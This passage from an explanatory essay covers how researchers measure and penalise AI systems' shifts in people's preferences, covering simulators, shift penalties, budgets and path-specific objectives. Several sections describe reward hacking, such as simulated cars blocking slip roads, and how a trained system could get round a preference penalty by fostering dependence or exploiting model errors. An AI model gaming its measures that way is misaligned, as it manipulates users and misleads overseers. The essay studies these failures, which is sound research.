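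The bias increases with the number of possible outcomes. With ten equally common answers instead of two, it is about 0.17. If researchers record a yes-or-no opinion every week for ten weeks, there are 1,024 possible histories. If all are equally likely, few people in one group will match anyone in the other, and the estimated total variation will average about 0.9 even though the path laws are identical.

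A permutation test shows whether the observed distance is larger than chance would produce:

1. Calculate the distance between the two groups.
2. Pool everyone, randomly divide them into two new groups of the original sizes, and calculate the distance again.
3. Repeat this many times, and count how often the new distance is at least as large as the original one.

If the path laws are the same, it makes no difference which group a person belongs to, so the original distance should be typical of the distances found after reshuffling. Suppose 62 of 100 people hold the opinion in one group and 50 of 100 in the other, so the total variation distance is 0.12. About 12% of reshuffles produce a distance at least that large, so the result is weak evidence of an effect.

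Researchers must reshuffle each person's whole history rather than individual answers, because one person's answers are related. If they assigned feeds to whole towns, they must reshuffle towns. They can subtract the average reshuffled distance from the observed one to correct for the bias. This works well when the true distance is near zero but tends to overcorrect when it is large, because random differences then partly cancel out.

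None of this corrects for a wrong model. A researcher can simulate a million users under each policy, which removes nearly all the sampling bias and makes even tiny differences statistically significant. A significant result then shows only that the simulated path laws differ, not that the real ones do.

### A simulation where the true distance is known

Carroll and colleagues can measure the effect of an imperfect model because they know the true preferences of their simulated users. They trained recommenders with either the true dynamics or a model learned from 7,500 trajectories of past choices, then evaluated each recommender both ways. The table gives the distance from natural preference shifts over ten steps, calculated by subtraction from the values they report.

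| Reinforcement-learning recommender | Trained on | True distance | Distance under learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | True dynamics | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| Penalised | True dynamics | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Unpenalised | Learned model | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Penalised | Learned model | 1.05 | 1.37 |

The learned model ranks the unpenalised and penalised systems correctly in both cases but greatly underestimates the difference. For the systems trained on the true dynamics, the gap shrinks from 7.87 to 1.99, and the unpenalised system's distance falls from 12 to 2.3 times the penalised system's. A regulator who used the learned model and investigated only systems with a distance above 4 would miss the unpenalised one.

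Most of the error for that system comes from the baseline. With natural preferences, users would have got a value of −1.09 from the items they picked, but the learned model predicts 2.05. This accounts for 3.14 of the 5.05 points by which the model underestimates the distance. The other 1.91 points come from underestimating how much users liked those items after the recommender had changed their preferences, predicting 5.58 instead of 7.49.

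The correct ranking is encouraging but not very surprising, because the true distances are so far apart. The learned model might well misrank the two myopic recommenders, whose true distances are 3.70 without the penalty and 3.10 with it. The difference of 0.60 is smaller than the model's error for three of the four systems in the table. The conditions were also favourable, because the choice model was correct and the data included many examples of feeds close to the baseline.

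### Language models as simulated users

Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate users, and these simulated users could replace both the choice model and the human-dynamics model. A simulated person could go through months of interaction under each policy from exactly the same starting point. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found problems at several steps of this process.

A simulation must first give its simulated people the right initial preferences. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) created about 1,200 characters based on respondents to the World Values Survey and had three language models play them in around 4,000 conversations. More than half of the characters did not express their assigned values at the start, while only 2–7% drifted away from them later. Removing demographic details made some models more faithful to the assigned values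 but did not solve the problem. Any distance calculated from such a simulation would describe the wrong population.

Simulated people also need to change as real people do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) asked 391 people for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts or weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three messages from peers. A language model tried to predict each participant's response from the same information and a profile of the person. The models had difficulty doing this. The overall distribution of opinions barely changed, so a simulator that predicted no change at all would have matched the final distribution quite well. Matching the distribution of opinions at one point in time is therefore poor evidence that a simulator can predict change.

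*Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) found that language models often produced overall opinion changes similar to those of an established mathematical model. But the language models were less sensitive and tended to change opinions abruptly instead of gradually. An adapted Wasserstein distance calculated from such a simulation could be badly wrong even if the average change were correct, because the distance depends on how early people's later opinions become predictable.

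Simulated users may also change too little from day to day. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, analysed three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. They compared each day's categories of interest with the next day's. On average, 63% of the categories found across the two days appeared on only one of them, compared with 17% in an existing set of synthetic conversations. Part of this difference may come from comparing video viewing with conversation, and what people watch also depends on what the platform shows them. In separate tests, Chen and colleagues found that language models made users too active, too positive and too similar to one another. This similarity would inflate any shift reported in standard deviations.

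*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people completing tasks with the help of an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration, and the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. A simulator that is too cooperative would probably fail to show users coming to dislike something because an AI system keeps pushing it on them.

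Population-level results can be more accurate than individual ones. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each of the 530 participants. The simulation recovered the overall ranking of the four language models participants had compared. But it predicted individual judgements far less accurately than was possible given how consistent the participants were, and the simulated users' feedback led conversations in different directions. A simulator like this might show which of two AI systems has the larger average effect, but it would be a poor basis for estimating the average personal distance.

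Many of these studies used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, so current simulators may be better. Researchers should test the simulator they plan to use, because the choice can change the result. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites evidence of this from tests of AI agents. It also cites Li and Ji, who argue for judging simulations by the effects they predict. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) includes a test of this kind, which compares how simulated and real users change their feedback after an AI agent makes a mistake.

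For preference distances, the equivalent test is to simulate both groups of a randomised experiment and compare the simulated difference between them with the measured one. For example, a simulator of X users should reproduce the finding that turning the algorithmic feed on shifted political attitudes, while turning it off had no comparable effect. An unpublished experiment would be a better test, because the results of a published one may be in the language model's training data.

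## What does an AI system do when the distance becomes a penalty?

Once researchers can estimate a preference distance, they can train an AI system to keep it small. They usually do this with a *shift penalty*, multiplying the distance by a weight and subtracting the result from the system's score during training. But training then favours any behaviour that lowers the measured distance, including behaviour that changes people just as much as before.

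### The penalised objective

Carroll and colleagues (2022) subtract two distances from engagement, one from users' initial preferences and one from their natural preferences under a random recommender. Let $E$ be the total value of the chosen items under the user's current preferences, $E_0$ their value under the initial preferences and $E_{\text{nat}}$ their value under the natural ones. The engagement-weighted distances are then $E - E_0$ and $E - E_{\text{nat}}$. With weights $a$ and $b$, the objective is

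$$E - a(E - E_0) - b(E - E_{\text{nat}}) = (1-a-b)\,E + a\,E_0 + b\,E_{\text{nat}}.$$

The recommender therefore maximises a weighted sum of three valuations of the same items. Carroll and colleagues give all three equal weight, which corresponds to $a = b = 1/3$. (Their pseudocode adds the penalty, which would reward shifts, but the objective they state subtracts it.)

Smaller weights might have been enough in the simulation. A calculation from the reported totals shows that the penalised reinforcement learner scores higher than the unpenalised one once $a$ and $b$ each exceed about 0.14. The penalty reduced engagement, as judged by current preferences, by about 30%.

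When $a + b = 1$, the user's current preferences drop out of the objective. When $a + b$ exceeds 1, their weight is negative, so the recommender scores higher when users like its items less. Suppose $a = b = 1$, the feed contains only music, and a user would have loved music under either baseline. Each item scores $-1 + 1 + 1 = 1$ if the user still loves music, and $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$ if the recommender has made the user hate it. This can happen only because the engagement-weighted distance, unlike a metric, can be negative. Carroll and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the weight on current engagement at 1 and choosing the other two weights, which keeps $a + b$ below 1 as long as both are positive.

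### Penalties, budgets and bans

A penalty lets a system cause any amount of change if the gain in engagement is large enough. An alternative is a budget, which sets a maximum distance whatever the gain. Suppose a company can choose between three chatbots. One does nothing, one is useful but also changes what people want, and one manipulates them.

| Chatbot | Engagement | Distance | Score with weight 1 | Score with weight 2 |
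|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful | 5 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Manipulative | 10 | 6 | 4 | −2 |

No penalty weight makes the useful chatbot the best choice. Below a weight of about 1.67 the manipulative chatbot is best, and above it the chatbot that does nothing is best. Limiting the distance to 5 makes the useful chatbot the best choice, but only if the limit applies to each person. If it applies to the average, the company can manipulate five users out of six and ignore the sixth, which gives an average distance of 5 and an average engagement of 8.3.

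Kanwal and Tran propose a budget with two limits. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance between average preferences under the system and the baseline at time $t$, the system must satisfy

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \leq B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_t \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t.$$

The second limit is meant to control the speed of change, but $\Delta_t$ is the whole gap at time $t$, so a system could open the maximum gap in a single step. Controlling the speed would require a limit on how much the gap grows between steps. Under the first limit, a lasting shift adds to the total at every step, so even a small permanent change will eventually exceed the limit. Because both limits compare averages, shifts in opposite directions can cancel out.

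The strictest option is to require equal path laws, meaning that people's preferences must evolve exactly as they would if the system did nothing. Carroll and colleagues (2024) analyse an objective that maximises reward under this condition, as judged by people's current preferences. In most of their examples, inaction is the only optimal policy. The condition stops the system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which would otherwise make total reward positive from the third step onwards, because he rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. But it also rules out any help that would change what someone wants.

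### Staying close to a trusted policy

More experimental evidence exists on a related penalty, which keeps an AI system close to a policy its designers trust. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses it against *reward hacking*, where a system does well on the proxy reward it was trained on but badly by the true standard its designers had in mind. In the paper's traffic simulation, for example, the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on commuting times. Without a penalty, self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while everyone else waited.

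Penalties were also tested in four other settings: lockdown policy in a simulated pandemic, insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients, a language model trained on human preferences, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. Some penalties compare the actions that the trained and trusted policies would take in the same situation. Others compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there. The table gives median true reward (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and insulin.

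| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, Kullback–Leibler | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy, Kullback–Leibler | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
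| Occupancy, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse in true reward. In the pandemic and insulin simulations, however, penalties on actions did not meaningfully improve on the trusted policy. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes nearly the same actions as the trusted one, but the patient's blood sugar gradually leaves the healthy range. Comparing occupancy measures detects this because they include the blood sugar levels that patients reach.

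The choice of divergence made less difference. If a situation is 100 times as common under the trained policy as under the trusted one, each visit adds $\log 100$, or 4.6, to the Kullback–Leibler divergence but 99 to chi-squared. Chi-squared therefore discourages situations that are rare under the trusted policy much more strongly. It did better in all four settings where the two are compared on occupancy in the table, though often by a small margin. When the penalty compared situations but not actions, Kullback–Leibler did better in the pandemic simulation (−10.24 against −10.68) and in traffic.

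These figures are optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method's results at the penalty weight that scored best on the true reward, which a designer relying on a proxy would not know. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the true reward to choose the divergence as well. Even with the best weight, staying close to the trusted policy can give up most of the possible improvement. The chi-squared occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the available improvement in the insulin simulation but only 11% in the pandemic one.

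Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the trusted policy, and $p$ the improvement in the proxy, in standard deviations. The true reward then improves by at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(p - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

standard deviations, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. With $r = 0.8$, $p = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the guaranteed improvement is 0.25.

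In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead train the system against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their penalty subtracts $p^2$ from $\chi^2$, and in the same example the guarantee rises to 0.28. The two guarantees become positive at the same point, so the new one certifies no additional policies as improvements. The paper reports better worst-case results than the original method in every environment tested, as one would expect from a method trained for the worst case.

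### What carries over to preferences

The insulin result applies to AI systems that interact with people for a long time. Developers of language models commonly use a Kullback–Leibler penalty to keep a model's replies similar to those of an earlier version. For a single reply, penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ when developers train models on longer conversations. By the chain rule and Pinsker's inequality, an average divergence of 0.01 per reply limits the total variation distance between users' preference paths to about 0.22 after ten replies. After 1,000 replies, the bound is above 1, the largest value the distance can take, so it no longer limits preference change. A designer who wants to limit that change therefore needs to penalise shifts in users' preferences as well as changes in the system's replies.

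Other parts of the method are harder to transfer:

- **Observation:** Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the occupancy penalty by training a second network to tell the two policies' situations apart. Blood sugar is measurable, but preferences would have to come from a choice model or a survey.
- **Order:** An occupancy measure pools all time steps. If Ana and Ben swap scores, the pooled distribution stays the same, so the penalty is zero.
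- **New preferences:** The guarantee covers only situations that the trusted policy sometimes reaches. If nobody would develop an interest in astronomy under the baseline, the chi-squared penalty on an AI tutor that inspires one is infinite.
- **A fixed standard:** The guarantee assumes one true reward that stays the same. When a person's preferences change, it is unclear which of them should play that role.

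Resetting the reference is another technique that could be harmful here. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) finds that periodically replacing the trusted language model with the current one gives a significantly higher true reward than keeping the reference fixed. If designers reset the reference for people's preferences every month, a limit of 1 point a month would allow a shift of 12 points a year, and each monthly report would still show the system within its limit.

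### How a system can get round the penalty

The self-driving cars raised average speed by making some people wait, and the proxy barely counted that waiting. A preference penalty can fail in the same way. If a system can increase engagement by making people either more partisan or more dependent on it, and the penalty counts only partisanship, training will favour dependence. The measured distance will then be small even though people have changed as much as before.

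A small distance is weaker evidence that a system has little effect on preferences if the system was trained to minimise that distance. One remedy is to keep some questions and at least one distance measure out of training, and use them only to evaluate the finished system. This stops working once developers use the evaluation results to choose between systems.

Training can also exploit errors in the human-dynamics model. Suppose every available policy has a true distance of 1, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest estimate will average about 0.62 among six policies and about 0.03 among 1,000. Searching over more policies therefore makes training more likely to find one whose distance the model badly underestimates.

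This did not happen in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation. The penalised recommender trained on a learned model was slightly closer to natural preferences than the model predicted, and its total over the three valuations was only 3% lower than when trained on the true dynamics (15.52 compared with 16.05). But the recommenders could choose between only six kinds of feed, which gave them few ways to exploit errors. A chatbot can choose between far more replies. Its developers could penalise behaviour that the learned model has little data on, as the treatment-planning method with signatures does, and test the trained system in a randomised experiment before releasing it widely.

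### When the penalty prevents welcome change

A penalty can also do harm when it works as intended. If the baseline is a person's initial preferences, the system is penalized when they change for any reason, so it has an incentive to prevent change. Carroll and colleagues warned of this in 2022, and their 2024 paper gives the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy the preferences he had at the start. If he initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Retraining the system on his later preferences may not help, because by then it may have reinforced the old ones.

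A natural baseline allows for changes that would have happened anyway, but only if the model predicts them. If someone becomes religious after a bereavement that the model could not foresee, the system will treat the change as its own effect and score higher by reversing it. The penalty also favours undoing good changes that the system did cause. If an AI tutor has awakened a student's interest in astronomy, letting that interest fade reduces the remaining distance from the baseline.

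The distance also treats Bob's conspiracy theories and Diana's new enthusiasm for exercise alike. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. If a system helped someone lose the desire to gamble, that change would use up the system's budget.

Carroll and colleagues replied in 2022 that the penalty is deliberately cautious, because designers can list only some of the changes they trust. This is reasonable for a video feed, which is rarely meant to change people. It is much less convincing for education or therapy, where designers would need a baseline, such as Kanwal and Tran's human tutor, that includes the intended change.

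Another reply is to let people judge the change. Kanwal and Tran add the condition that people should not regret what happened, judging by their final preferences. This condition alone would permit manipulation, because Bob the conspiracy theorist is glad he saw the conspiracy theories. They therefore combine it with the influence budget. Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test, under which the system must do at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Only inaction passes this test for both Bob and Diana.

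### Objectives that do not use a distance

Instead of measuring the shift, designers can also score the system by preferences it cannot change. In the penalised objective, this corresponds to $a + b = 1$. Only initial preferences count when $a = 1$, and only natural preferences when $b = 1$. The system then gains nothing from making people easier to please, because their new preferences do not affect the score.

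An AI system penalized for shifting preferences may still change them for other reasons. Carroll and colleagues (2024) adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he would keep this ambition and never act on it. An AI assistant that scores outcomes by his initial or natural preferences will encourage him to write. But once he is a poet, he hates it and rates each further step at −10. The assistant continues to encourage him because his initial and natural preferences both favor writing. A shift penalty would at least count the change in his preferences, and giving some weight to his current preferences would count his unhappiness.

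Scoring by natural preferences also lets a system benefit from changing what people pick, because the items being scored are still the ones that the changed user picks. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove this incentive as well. They draw a causal diagram in which the system's action can affect its reward both directly and by changing people's preferences. A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects that do not pass through preferences. To calculate it, the designers simulate the whole interaction as if preferences had followed their natural course, whatever the system did. They can take that course from a baseline policy, from a simple rule about how preferences usually develop, or from people's initial preferences.

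A small example shows how a path-specific objective differs from a penalty. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. The agent therefore adapts to changes it had no incentive to cause. Unlike a system with a shift penalty, it has no incentive to reverse those changes, which means it also has no incentive to pull the person out of the river.

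Farquhar and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. In the simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, and those who click are more likely to return. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. All three ways of choosing the natural course gave similar results, though the baseline policy did slightly better.

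Preferences still drifted, even when the recommendations were completely random. An accurate recommender often shows people what they already like, which strengthens those tastes even if the system has no incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political views might be fairly stable, since most people already encounter influences in many directions, but they consider stability hard to prove.

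An experiment with real users cannot establish the value of a path-specific objective beyond a single step, because it would have to observe how people respond to one feed while their preferences develop as they would have under another. Designers have to calculate that value in a simulation, so it depends on a model of human dynamics, just as a shift penalty does.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that needs no trusted policy. Before learning from a new experience, the agent simulates its further training with and without it, and scores the two resulting policies using its current estimate of what is valuable. It discards the experience if learning from it would lead to the lower-scoring policy. In four grid worlds and three simulated robotics tasks, this prevented reward hacking and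 performed about as well as training on the true reward. The method needs initial data that contain no reward hacking. For preferences, the equivalent would be data from people whom no AI system had yet influenced. Judging later changes by an estimate based on those data could hold people to their old preferences, as Charlie's chatbot does.
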